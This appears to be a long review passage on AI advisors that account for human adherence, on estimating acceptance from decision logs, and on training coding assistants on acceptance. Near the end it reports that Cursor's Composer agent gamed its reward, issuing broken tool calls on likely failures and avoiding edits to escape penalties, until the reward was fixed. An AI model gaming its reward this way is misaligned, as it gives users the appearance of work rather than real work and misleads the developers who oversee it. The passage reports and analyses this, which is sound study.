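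The Flappy Bird test used two kinds of simulated players, those that went after stars and those that avoided walls. Both followed most advice 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.3, the advisor gave the star-chasers little advice in the part of the course with almost no walls, and gave the wall-avoiders little advice where there were few stars. Because the players were simulated, the test doesn't show whether people would keep following advice at a constant rate.

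In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) use Q-learning, which doesn't need a model of the environment. Q-learning keeps a score for each action in each state and adjusts it after every step. Their version gives weight θ to the score of the best next action and 1 − θ to the score of the habitual one. In the example, the score would settle at 5 for route A and 6 for route B. They assume that adherence is the same everywhere and that the advisor already knows the person's habit, which is a fixed action in each state.

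The advisor estimates θ from how often the person's action matches the recommendation. But as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, a match is not evidence of adherence when the advice is the same as the person's habit. If the two coincide in half of all steps and true adherence is 0.5, counting every match gives an estimate of 0.75, and the advisor would wrongly recommend A.

Faros and colleagues prove that the scores converge to the right values if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. Their simulations used a learning rate of 0.9, which doesn't meet that condition if it stays constant. In simulated inventory and machine-replacement problems with adherence of 0.7, the method earned more than ordinary Q-learning or the habit alone. When adherence was below 0.5, it did only slightly better than the habit.

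### When advice changes later adherence

All these methods treat adherence as a fixed trait, but people learn from what happens when they follow advice. This learning can link decisions that would otherwise be separate. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, people solve a series of unrelated problems with an AI's help and update their trust after seeing whether the AI and their own final answer were right. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that adherence could depend on the advice itself, but expect this to make complex problems intractable. They also warn that a rule for updating adherence could be based on a wrong assumption about why people reject advice.

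Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, solve a small problem of this kind. Their example is a car that gives collision warnings to someone parking in their own garage, until they start to ignore the warnings. In the model, a simulated person makes a series of decisions in familiar or unfamiliar settings. They are always right in familiar ones and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The AI's advice is always correct, and the person's engagement, a number between 0 and 1, is the probability that they follow it. Engagement changes after each step:

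| What happens | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|
| The AI advises, but the person would have been right anyway | Falls by 30% |
| The person follows advice that corrects an error | Rises by 30% of the distance to 1 |
| The person ignores advice and gets it wrong | Rises by 30% of the distance to 1 |
| The AI stays silent and the person is right | Unchanged |
| The AI stays silent and the person is wrong | Rises by 30% of the distance to 1 |

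After three needless pieces of advice, someone who began by following everything follows only 34% of the advice. The AI can't observe engagement, so it estimates engagement from the person's results and looks several steps ahead before deciding whether to speak. In one run, this strategy led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% when the AI always advised and 77% when it never did. In the paper's wider set of simulations with the same main settings, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%. Staying silent at the right times raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points over always advising. When the person was right no more than 80% of the time in familiar settings, the best strategy was to advise every time.

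Unlike in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty for unnecessary advice, because such advice already does harm by leading the person to ignore good advice later. However, this harm depends on the rules in the table, which Steyvers and Mayer did not test on people. The advantage is probably small partly because, under these rules, a person who ignores the advice and gets the decision wrong quickly starts listening again. The rules also require the person to know what they would have decided without the advice.

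*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) models health advice for construction workers and makes almost the opposite assumption. After a warning, trust rises if the worker's health suffers by more than a certain amount and falls otherwise. A worker who heeds a warning and stays well therefore trusts the system less, as though the warning had been a false alarm. If the system gives no advice and something goes wrong, trust falls in the construction model, whereas engagement rises in Steyvers and Mayer's. An advisor built on one model could therefore lose the trust of people whose behavior fits the other.

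People may also stop following advice because they are tired. In *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025), each treatment that a patient completes temporarily lowers the chance that they will complete another, and more demanding treatments lower it further. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of receiving a recommendation from the effect of carrying it out, and either can raise or lower the patient's engagement the next day.

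Suppose each recommendation lowers a patient's engagement by 0.5 and following it raises engagement by 0.8. On average, a recommendation then builds engagement only if the patient is more than 62.5% likely to follow it. For a patient below that level, each demanding recommendation makes the next less likely to succeed, so the advisor might do better to start with something easier. Pulick and colleagues tested an algorithm that learns these effects for each patient, on synthetic patients based on data from a trial that aimed to reduce sitting at work. In the worst outcomes, its shortfall from the ideal was a third to a half of the next-best method's. For some types of patient, simpler methods that didn't plan ahead were good enough.

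### People following a tip through a game

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) describes a study in which people received advice about linked decisions. Participants managed a virtual kitchen, assigning the chopping, cooking and plating of burgers to workers with different skills. In one version, the chef, who was the fastest worker, left after two of the six rounds. An algorithm used records of earlier games to choose the one-line tip that would help most if people followed it. Bastani and colleagues used this criterion because they found it hard to predict in advance whether people would adopt a tip.

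The theory above implies that ignoring adherence like this is risky. Lee and Sinchaisri's *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* summarises the results for 1,011 participants. The algorithm's tip was to have the server cook twice, which seemed wrong because the server is slow at cooking. Only 24–48% of participants adopted it, compared with 83–88% for a tip from earlier players to have the server cook once. Yet 19% of those who saw the algorithm's tip reached the best possible result in the final round, compared with under 1% of the others. This measure favours the algorithm's tip, since the server cooked twice in every perfect round that Lee and Sinchaisri quote. Still, the results show that advice can help even if most people ignore it, provided that those who ignore it are no worse off.

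Lee and Sinchaisri also analysed comments from the 247 participants who received the algorithm's tip. They give some participants' results for the last four rounds, in which the shortest possible time was 34 steps:

| Participant's response | Times the server cooked | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Tried the tip, then dropped it | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 41, 38, 38, 38 |
| Ignored the tip, then tried it | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 38, 38, 34, 34 |
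| Treated the tip as a rule | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 36, 37, 36, 37 |

The first participant did worse in the round where they followed the tip, because having the server cook twice saves time only if the player also rearranges the other work, which the tip didn't explain. The participant decided the tip was bad and never tried it again. The second participant tried it only when their own strategy had stopped improving, and immediately reached the best possible time.

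These are selected cases, but bad results were among the three most common reasons people gave for not using the tip, along with the tip being counterintuitive and hard to put into practice. In a follow-up study, the same three problems were most closely linked to whether people intended to use the tip. If one bad attempt can end adherence for good, the advisor may do better to start with advice that works even when people follow it clumsily, and save the counterintuitive tip until the advisor can also explain the steps that make it work.

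## Estimating acceptance from records of decisions

A developer who trains an advisor for team utility needs acceptance probabilities, which usually come from records of what people decided after seeing advice. These records show how often people agreed with the AI, but agreement doesn't prove that they accepted its advice, because they might have chosen the same answer without it. Suppose that people working alone give the AI's answer in 70 of 100 cases, and people who see its advice give it in 82. The agreement rate is 82%, but in 70 of those cases people would have given the same answer anyway. The advice changed 12 of the other 30 decisions, so the acceptance rate is 40%.

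This figure assumes that nobody moved away from the advice. If seeing the recommendation turned people against it in 5 of the 70 cases, then 17 of the other 30 decisions must have switched towards it, and the acceptance rate is 57%. A comparison of totals shows only the difference between the two movements. If nobody moves away, the formula is

**acceptance = (agreement with advice − agreement without advice) ÷ (1 − agreement without advice)**

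The same final agreement rate of 82% can therefore reflect very different responses to advice:

| Agreement without advice | Acceptance rate if agreement with advice is 82% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 82% | 0% |

An override rate has the same weakness. The merchants who overrode a decision tool 71% of the time followed it 29% of the time, but they would have made some of those choices without the tool. By the formula, their acceptance rate was at most 29% and could have been zero.

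*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance only for recommendations that differ from the person's own judgement, as Wolczynski and colleagues do for acceptance. Researchers don't always make this distinction. For *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. They kept 22 of 729 search results, and excluded several studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching.

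### What each kind of record shows

If people record a judgement before they see the advice and another afterwards, a developer can count acceptance directly. Vara's alerts always contradict a verdict the radiologist has already reached, so their 48% acceptance rate is the share of alerts that led the radiologist to change that verdict.

Even a direct count of accepted recommendations can include changes that the advice didn't cause. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated acceptance in ten existing datasets. In two of them, endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips alone, then again with an AI's advice at least two weeks later. Doctors sometimes change their minds on a second viewing even without advice. If they do so 10% of the time in a yes-or-no decision, they will seem to accept 10% of the advice that contradicts their first diagnosis, even if they never read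 it. A developer can correct for this by having another group diagnose the clips twice without advice.

When different people judged the cases with and without advice, Berger and colleagues used those without advice as a control group. For each case, they calculated how much more often the advised group gave the AI's answer than the control group did, and divided this by the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI. They set the result to zero if everyone in the control group agreed with the AI, or if the advised group agreed with it less often than the control group did. They then averaged the results over all cases.

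This calculation can give a positive acceptance rate even when advice has no effect. In one dataset, about five people in each condition judged each hotel review. Suppose 60% of people would agree with the AI on every review, with or without advice. With five people in each group, the advised group will agree more often than the control group on some reviews by chance, and less often on others. The method counts the chance increases and sets the decreases to zero, so on average it gives an acceptance rate of 22%. Adding up the changes over all reviews before dividing would remove most of this error. The error is much smaller in the other three datasets of this kind, which had roughly 90 to 240 judgements per case.

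If the records contain only final decisions, the developer has to estimate what people would have decided alone. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, did this with a separate group of 53 people who predicted diabetes from patients' records without help. A model fitted to this group predicted people's unaided decisions correctly 67% of the time, which is a weak basis for counting acceptance. For example, a developer might use such a model to guess the unaided answers of a person who ignores all advice. If the model's errors are unrelated to the AI's advice, about a third of the guesses that contradict the advice will be wrong. In those cases the person would have given the AI's answer anyway, but their agreement looks like acceptance.

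Li and colleagues fit the effect of advice within a model of how people decide, instead of using a simple count. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* also uses a cognitive model to infer people's hidden reliance strategies. Such a model can use information that a count leaves out, but its accuracy depends on whether people decide the way it assumes. The developer can test the model on people who record a first answer, though recording an answer may make them more reluctant to change it.

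Logs from code editors have the same gap, since an accepted suggestion may be what the programmer was about to type.

### Why one acceptance rate isn't enough

On average across the ten datasets, the AI correctly contradicted people in 21% of cases and wrongly contradicted them in 13%. People accepted 34% of the correct contradictions and 20% of the wrong ones. Per 100 cases, advice therefore corrected about 7.1 errors and introduced 2.6, a net gain of 4.5 correct decisions.

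The overall acceptance rate for contradictions was about 29%. A developer who applied that rate to right and wrong advice alike would predict 6.0 corrections and 3.7 new errors, a net gain of only 2.3. With a disagreement cost α of 0.1, the 34 contradictions cost 3.4. The developer would conclude that the advice did more harm than good and withhold it, when it was in fact worth 1.1 more than it cost. The withholding rule from earlier should then use separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, *p*₁ and *p*₀:

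***q* × *p*₁ − (1 − *q*) × *p*₀ > α**

The datasets cover very different tasks, such as detecting skin cancer and fake videos, so these averages may not describe any one task well. They still show that people have some ability to tell right advice from wrong, which an overall acceptance rate hides.

People can also accept the right amount of advice but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate this error from accepting too much or too little advice by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. Suppose there are 100 contradictions, and the AI is right in 80% of the first 50 and 40% of the other 50. The ideal decision-maker accepts the first 50 and rejects the rest, which gives 70 right decisions. A real person who accepts 30 contradictions at random gets 46 right. If the ideal decision-maker could accept only 30, it would choose them all from the first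 group and get 58 right. The real person therefore loses 12 right decisions by accepting too little advice and another 12 by choosing badly which contradictions to accept.

A developer would address these losses in different ways. A person who accepts too little advice may need to see the AI's record, while a person who chooses badly which advice to accept needs help telling the two groups apart. To measure the losses separately, the developer needs people's own judgements and the AI's recommendations as well as the final decisions.

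Berger and colleagues mainly set out to compare advice with a method that doesn't need an acceptance model. A person and an AI judge each case independently, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Over the ten datasets, this method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people with AI advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice as often as advised people accepted such advice. The second person also sided with the AI in 53% of the disagreements where it was wrong, but these were less common.

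The method takes extra work, because a second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also relies on people being reasonably good at the task. On the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, three forms of advice with explanations did better than this method. An organisation that can get a second person's judgement may still prefer that to estimating acceptance.

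### How ordinary records mislead

Most organisations have only a log of recommendations, decisions and some outcomes, with no control group. A developer can draw wrong conclusions from each part of the log.

Systems often show advice selectively, and an acceptance rate estimated from their logs doesn't apply to advice they never showed. Vara's rate covers alerts about examinations that the software classifies as highly suspicious, and radiologists might accept a far smaller share if it also raised alerts about doubtful ones. If people receive advice only on request, the log contains only the cases where they wanted help.

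Advice also varies with the difficulty of the case. Suppose the AI is confident about easy cases, where people would agree with it 90% of the time without seeing its advice, and unsure about hard ones, where they would agree 50% of the time. If people in both groups accept 40% of the recommendations that contradict their own judgment, final agreement is 94% for easy cases and 70% for hard ones. A developer who fits a model to final agreement would conclude that people respond strongly to the AI's confidence, although it has no effect on acceptance.

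People may know things that the data don't contain. Suppose an AI recommends an operation for 100 patients whose records look the same. The surgeon can see that 40 of them are too frail and operates on the other 60, who do well. In the log, good outcomes follow whenever the surgeon accepted the recommendation. If the developer concludes that the surgeon should have accepted it more often and designs a more persuasive advisor, it will harm the frail patients.

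Outcomes can be missing for the same reason. Suppose an advisor recommends refusing 200 loans, and loan officers override 50 of the refusals. If 40 of those 50 borrowers repay, the advice seems to have been wrong 80% of the time. But the officers chose those borrowers because they had some reason to trust them, and nobody learns whether the other 150 would have repaid. More records of the same kind won't fix this, because the officers' decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.

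### Learning from changes in the advice

The most reliable remedy is to vary the advice at random. If a system withholds its recommendation in a random tenth of cases, those cases are on average as difficult as the rest, and people know as much about them that the system doesn't. The average difference in decisions between cases with and without advice is then the effect of the advice. This assumes that advice on one case doesn't affect decisions on others, which is doubtful if people learn from the advice or lose trust in it. The developer can instead randomly assign whole groups of people to work with or without advice, but then needs many more people for the same precision.

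A change in a deployed system can serve as an unplanned experiment. If a hospital lowers the score at which its software labels a patient "high risk" from 70 to 60, patients who score between 60 and 70 now get a label that similar patients didn't get before. The developer can compare doctors' decisions about these patients before and after the change. The comparison is fair only if nothing else changed at the same time and the label still means the same to doctors, who may take it less seriously once it appears more often.

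A fault that shows wrong scores for some cases is also informative, because it separates the displayed score from the facts of the case, which normally go together. If people follow the wrong scores as readily as the right ones, they are probably responding to the displayed score, but if they override the wrong ones more often, they must be using other information. The fault has to affect cases more or less at random. People also must not know about it, because otherwise their decisions show only how they respond to a system they know is broken.

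Random variation in advice can also help researchers estimate the effect of the advised action. Suppose that recommending an operation raises the share of patients who have it from 70% to 82% and the recovery rate from 60% to 63%. If the recommendation affects recovery only by changing who has the operation, those extra 12 patients in every 100 must account for the 3 extra recoveries. The operation therefore raises their chance of recovery by 25 percentage points. Statisticians call the recommendation an instrumental variable because it changes the decision without otherwise affecting the outcome.

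The calculation again assumes that advice never leads anyone to do the opposite of what it recommends, and its result applies only to patients whose treatment the recommendation changed. It fails if advice affects patients in ways other than changing their treatment. A doctor who rejects a warning may still watch the patient more closely, and the calculation would count any benefit from this extra care as an effect of the operation.

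### Recommendations as encouragement

Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, treats a recommendation as an encouragement, like a reminder or a discount, which makes an action more likely but can't compel it. Under certain assumptions, the value of recommending an action in a given kind of case is

**increase in the chance that people take the action × average benefit of the action**

In the example, the first term is 12 percentage points, not the 40% acceptance rate. The 12 points already account for people who would have taken the action anyway, so a developer who wants only the value of a recommendation doesn't need to estimate the acceptance rate.

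Separating the two terms shows why a recommendation has little value. Suppose a recommendation raises the chance of treatment by 50 percentage points in one group and 10 in another, and treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 points in the first group and 40 in the second. Recommending treatment then raises the chance of recovery by 5 points in the first group and 4 in the second. An advisor that can make only one recommendation should make it to the first group. But the second group benefits more from treatment, and finding a better way to reach them might do more good than any change to the advisor.

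Zhou applies this to a pilot programme in San Francisco, where households that receive food assistance must complete an interview each year to keep it. The encouragement was a text message reminder, the action was completing the interview, and the outcome was benefits the following year. Among white recipients, those who would benefit most from the interview also tended to respond most to the reminder, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Among other recipients, the correlation was 0.45, and the reminder raised their chance of completing the interview by less. Zhou suggests language barriers as one possible reason.

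A rule that sent reminders where their estimated effect was largest would therefore favour white recipients, even though the people it selected from the two groups would benefit about equally from the interview. Recipients could opt in to the reminders, however, and if those who did were better organised, that may explain some of the reminders' apparent effect.

Most AI advisors always give the same recommendation for the same data, so the log of decisions never shows how people decide identical cases when the advice differs. Zhou points out that people's decisions still vary, because some doctors treat a patient whom others would not. If the recorded data explain these differences well enough, the log can show how much the treatment helps, and only people's response to a new recommendation remains unknown.

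The developer can then put limits on the unknown part. Suppose doctors treat 30% of a certain kind of patient when the software calls them low risk, and treatment raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points. If a "high risk" label would never make doctors treat fewer of these patients, it would raise the treatment rate by 0 to 70 percentage points, and so raise the recovery rate by 0 to 3.5 percentage points. An advisor can use the lower limit where caution matters most.

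Zhou's approach assumes that people have little or no important information beyond what is in the data. If they have a little, the developer can test how much the results depend on it. The assumption is awkward for advisors, because a main reason to leave a decision to a doctor is that the doctor knows things the data leave out. If advice varies at random, the developer can avoid the assumption by using an instrumental variable, but this doesn't work if the advice never varies.

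Nobody could make these comparisons for an Austrian tool that scored job seekers. According to Zhou, it gave women and foreign citizens lower scores, and so a lower priority for training. The employment agency replied that the scores only informed its caseworkers' decisions. The data protection authority stopped the tool, and by the time a court overturned that decision, the data no longer existed. Nobody could therefore check whether the lower scores had led caseworkers to offer women less training.

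### Predicting what individuals will do

In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) predict each person's response to advice by modelling people as weighing the utility of each option. They found that people's own judgement and confidence influenced their choices. They also found that people, unlike the rational user in Bansal and colleagues' model, distorted confidence when they evaluated utility.

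*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* argues that people often rely on AI because of an emotional response rather than a calculation. Its model gives each person a hidden level of trust, which changes as they work with the AI and determines whether they rely on it. The model predicted people's behaviour better than the baselines it was compared with. A model of this kind can predict that a person will respond differently to the same advice after working through more cases with the AI.

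Li and colleagues describe advice as a change in how people weigh the facts. Someone might give more weight to a patient's blood sugar than to their age. In this model, a recommendation to diagnose diabetes raises both weights if the person tends to trust AI and lowers them if they don't, and the change is larger when the AI is more confident. The researchers tested this with 202 crowdworkers. Of these, 53 worked alone, and the others received advice immediately, received it after giving a first answer, or saw only an explanation that highlighted two facts about the patient. The AI was right 87% of the time. Each person judged 30 patients, and the researchers fitted the models to half of the decisions and used them to predict the other half.

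| Model | Advice at once | Advice after a first answer | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' model | 80.0% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
| Logistic regression | 75.3% | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| XGBoost (a machine learning method) | 76.8% | 81.2% | 71.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' utility model | 73.9% | – | – |

The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the final decision. Li and colleagues' model did clearly better than the other models when people saw the advice from the start, slightly better when they saw it after giving a first answer, and slightly worse than logistic regression when they saw only an explanation. It also needed less data about each person, because it started with a general model of how people judge patients without advice and had to learn only how advice changed those judgments.

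These percentages are a poor measure of how well a model predicts acceptance. In Berger and colleagues' data, people gave up their own answer in about 10% of all cases. A rule predicting that everyone will keep their first answer would be right about 90% of the time, even though it assigns zero probability to anyone accepting advice that contradicts them. The comparison in the diabetes experiment didn't include this rule. For training an advisor, a fairer test would use only the cases where the advice contradicts the person.

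The team loss also uses probabilities, so a model has to estimate how likely each decision is, not just which one is more likely. The experiment measured the accuracy of these probabilities with log-loss. When advice came at once, the new model's average log-loss was 0.435, compared with 0.522 for the best alternative. This means the new model gave people's actual decisions a typical probability of roughly 65%, compared with 59% for the alternative and 50% for a coin toss.

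People in the experiment also differed in how advice affected them. Those who did best on a short test of reflective thinking moved more towards immediate advice than those who gave intuitive answers did. A developer who trains one advisor for everybody has to average over these differences, whereas a personal advisor needs enough decisions from each user to estimate them. The participants were lay people who judged patients from six facts, so the size of these effects could be quite different for doctors.

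### When the advisor changes

Training a new advisor with an acceptance model creates a difficulty, because the model describes how people responded to the old advisor. Wolczynski and colleagues, for example, propose that experts first practise with a general-purpose AI in a risk-free setting. The developer fits the acceptance model to their responses, then uses it to train a second advisor, which gives different advice from the first and gives it in different cases.

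Zhou states that the method assumes people will respond to each recommendation under the new policy as they did under the old one. The method is therefore most suitable for small changes to existing advice. A specialist advisor that gives up accuracy on easy cases may be a large change.

The new advisor may give kinds of advice that the old one rarely or never gave. If the old advisor almost never contradicted experts when they felt sure, the records contain little evidence of how they would respond. A fitted formula will still produce a probability for those cases, but only by extrapolating from other cases. Before training, the developer can check for this problem by counting the recorded contradictions at each combination of the person's confidence and the AI's.

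Training also tends to favour cases where the acceptance model overestimates acceptance. Suppose there are ten kinds of case, people accept 40% of contradictions in each, and the developer estimates each rate from 25 contradictions. By chance, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 55%. An advisor trained on these estimates will specialise in that kind of case, although the real rate there is still 40%. The developer can reduce the error by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, and can detect it by measuring acceptance on new data.

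Even if people's behaviour stays the same, average acceptance will change with the quality of the advice. At the rates in Berger and colleagues' datasets, people accept 29% of contradictions when 62% of them are right. They would accept 31% if the new advisor's contradictions were right 80% of the time, and 26% if only 40% were right. These differences are small, so a change in quality alone would not make the old estimate much less accurate.

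A change in trust could have a larger effect on acceptance. People who have learned that an AI is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence may apply the same discount to a new advisor whose 90% is accurate, and reject good advice until they learn otherwise. They may also keep trusting an advisor that has become worse on the cases they don't check. The developer can't estimate from the records how long people take to adjust, because it collected them before anyone had used the new advisor.

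Wolczynski and colleagues suggest monitoring an advisor's performance and retraining it when performance declines. The developer can also give the new advisor to a small, randomly chosen group first and compare the group's acceptance rate with the predicted rate, separately for right and wrong contradictions. If the rates differ, the developer can use the new records in the next acceptance model. Each new version may change people's behaviour again, so smaller changes between versions make the old records more useful.

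## Coding assistants and language models trained on acceptance

Programmers respond to so many suggestions that a company can retrain its advisor on fresh records several times a day. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next action and suggests it if the prediction's confidence is high enough. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) reports that the model behind Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain also describes how Cursor trains the model on users' responses by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

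In these records, a suggestion counts as accepted when the programmer presses a key, and often counts as rejected just because they didn't. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an editor plug-in that logs a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The plug-in therefore logs a rejection even when a programmer reads a suggestion, sees which function they need and types it themselves.

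### When to show a suggestion

The editor can always show nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a reward *r*, a rejected one incurs a penalty *c*, and silence earns zero. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *c* on average. This is positive only if

***p* > *c*/(*r* + *c*)**

In Jain's example, *r* is 0.75 and *c* is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.25. The average reward simplifies to *p* − 0.25, which is 0.35 for a suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *r* to *c*, so a developer who sets it at 25% has decided that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Unlike the withholding rule with a disagreement cost, this rule ignores whether the suggestion is right.

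The threshold applies to each suggestion, so the overall acceptance rate will be higher than the threshold. Raising that rate further can lower the total reward. Suppose the editor has ten suggestions with a 90% chance of acceptance and fifty with a 40% chance. Showing only the ten gives an acceptance rate of 90% and a total reward of 6.5. Showing all sixty lowers the acceptance rate to 48% but raises the reward to 14.

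One way to apply a threshold is to filter suggestions with a separate model. According to Jain, the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, did this with a logistic regression on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the model's score was below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the probability of acceptance. If so, the threshold implies that the benefit of one accepted suggestion offsets the harm of almost six rejected ones.

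Cursor instead trains the suggestion model itself, using a method called policy gradient. The model's output is partly random, and training makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalized ones less likely. This doesn't require fitting an acceptance model first, though Jain presumes that the network learns something like one internally. Because of the randomness, the model sometimes shows suggestions it would usually withhold, which provides some evidence about them, but very little once it almost always withholds them.

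The updates are correct only if the suggestions came from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their responses before the next update, a process that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This largely avoids training on responses to an old version of the advisor. But the method can't show how programmers will treat the suggestions after months of use, because each update uses only their immediate responses.

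### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, and almost all of the reduction was in suggestions they would have rejected.

GitHub reports a similar pattern for a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. It compared each release with the previous model on live requests. The last column below is the product of the first two changes, assuming all of GitHub's figures are relative changes.

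| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

With the November release, programmers accepted slightly fewer suggestions. Whether that is an improvement depends on *c*. If programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see about 75 and accept 29. With Jain's rewards, the total would almost double, from 5 to 9.8. With no penalty for rejections, it would fall. (These counts also leave out any change in how useful each accepted suggestion was.)

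Programmers disagree about the right value of *c*. Some told GitHub that the feature suggested edits too eagerly, and others wanted suggestions immediately and continuously. GitHub is exploring a version that adjusts to each person's history of accepting, dismissing or ignoring suggestions.

### What acceptance leaves out

Team utility counts the quality of the final code and the programmer's effort, whereas a reward for acceptance counts neither directly. The following example measures both kinds of suggestion in seconds of the programmer's time:

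| | Short completion | Long completion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of acceptance | 80% | 20% |
| Time to read it | 0.5 | 5 |
| Time saved if accepted | 2 | 60 |
| Average time saved, less reading | 1.1 | 7 |
| Average reward (*r* = 0.75, *c* = 0.25) | 0.55 | −0.05 |

An advisor trained on this reward would show the short completion and hide the long one, although the long one saves over six times as much time. Suppose, however, that one in ten of the long completions that programmers accept contains a bug that later takes 15 minutes to fix. Fixing these bugs takes an average of 18 seconds per suggestion, so the long completion wastes 11 seconds instead of saving 7. The reward is still −0.05, because it doesn't depend on what happens after the keypress.

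GitHub built the original Copilot to maximise acceptance rate. Its *The road to better completions* explains that this focus could wrongly favour many short, simple suggestions. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than Jain's example and accounts for a suggestion's size. But even a reward that accounts for size can favour suggesting what the programmer was about to type, because that is often the easiest suggestion to get accepted. Such a suggestion saves keystrokes but can't correct a mistake.

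GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. Its newer completion model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The model responded 35% sooner, which may explain part of both gains, since a late suggestion is less useful to someone who has kept typing. Measuring retained characters reveals suggestions that people accept and then delete, but it treats unnoticed bugs as successes because they stay in the code.

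GitHub uses these measures mainly to compare models. In training, it rewards completions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. An early version produced overlong completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. For next-edit suggestions, a large reasoning model sets the reward by grading each edit against written criteria. It can penalise bad edits that programmers would have accepted, and grade edits that no programmer has seen.

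Programmers may not want an edit that gets a good grade, so GitHub still tests promising models on live requests. Over one summer it tried nearly thirty candidates without finding one good enough to replace the model in use. It also tests its completion models offline by automatically accepting their suggestions and checking whether the code builds and passes its tests. This measures something close to standalone accuracy, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

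### Learning from what users do next

Cursor also trains Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands, on users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues base its reward partly on what happens after the agent acts, and they can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

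Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. One involved tool calls, which are the instructions an agent issues in order to act, such as a command to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so they never received a negative reward, and Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

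Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Under the show-or-hide rule, hiding a suggestion stops being the best choice once the user is likely enough to accept it, but a quirk in Composer's reward meant its incentive to avoid editing never reversed. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward. This resembles Bansal and colleagues' linear model on the Fico data, which held back until the simulated user never accepted its advice.

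Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real, because people who are trying to get work done will object. This is convincing for an agent that stops editing but less so for a subtle bug, since a faulty edit can persist without complaint because nobody has noticed the bug.

### Training with a simulated listener

People rarely leave a record of whether they believed a chatbot's answer, so researchers can train the chatbot with a second language model that plays the person. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simulated listener that accepts or rejects answers to trivia questions. The researchers told the listener to ignore its own knowledge and removed the answer itself from the text, so it had to judge by how confident the rest sounded. The listener resembles the threshold user in Bansal and colleagues' model, but it responds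 to tone and detail as well as stated confidence.

The researchers took 10,000 questions, generated ten responses to each and compared the responses in pairs. Their ranking also used the correct answer, which a reward for acceptance alone ignores:

| Answer and response | Reward for acceptance alone | Ranking in LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 0.75 | Joint best |
| Wrong and rejected | −0.25 | Joint best |
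| Right and rejected | −0.25 | Third |
| Wrong and accepted | 0.75 | Worst |

The gains also appeared with human annotators. In a test on 100 trivia questions, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the retrained model and about as many right ones. The retrained model hedged more when its confidence was low and answered "I don't know" more often.

This ranking still differs from team utility. A person who rejects a wrong answer avoids an error but still has to find the right answer, so accepting a right answer is worth more. LACIE ranks the two outcomes equally, so its training does not favor giving a confident right answer over hedging a wrong one.

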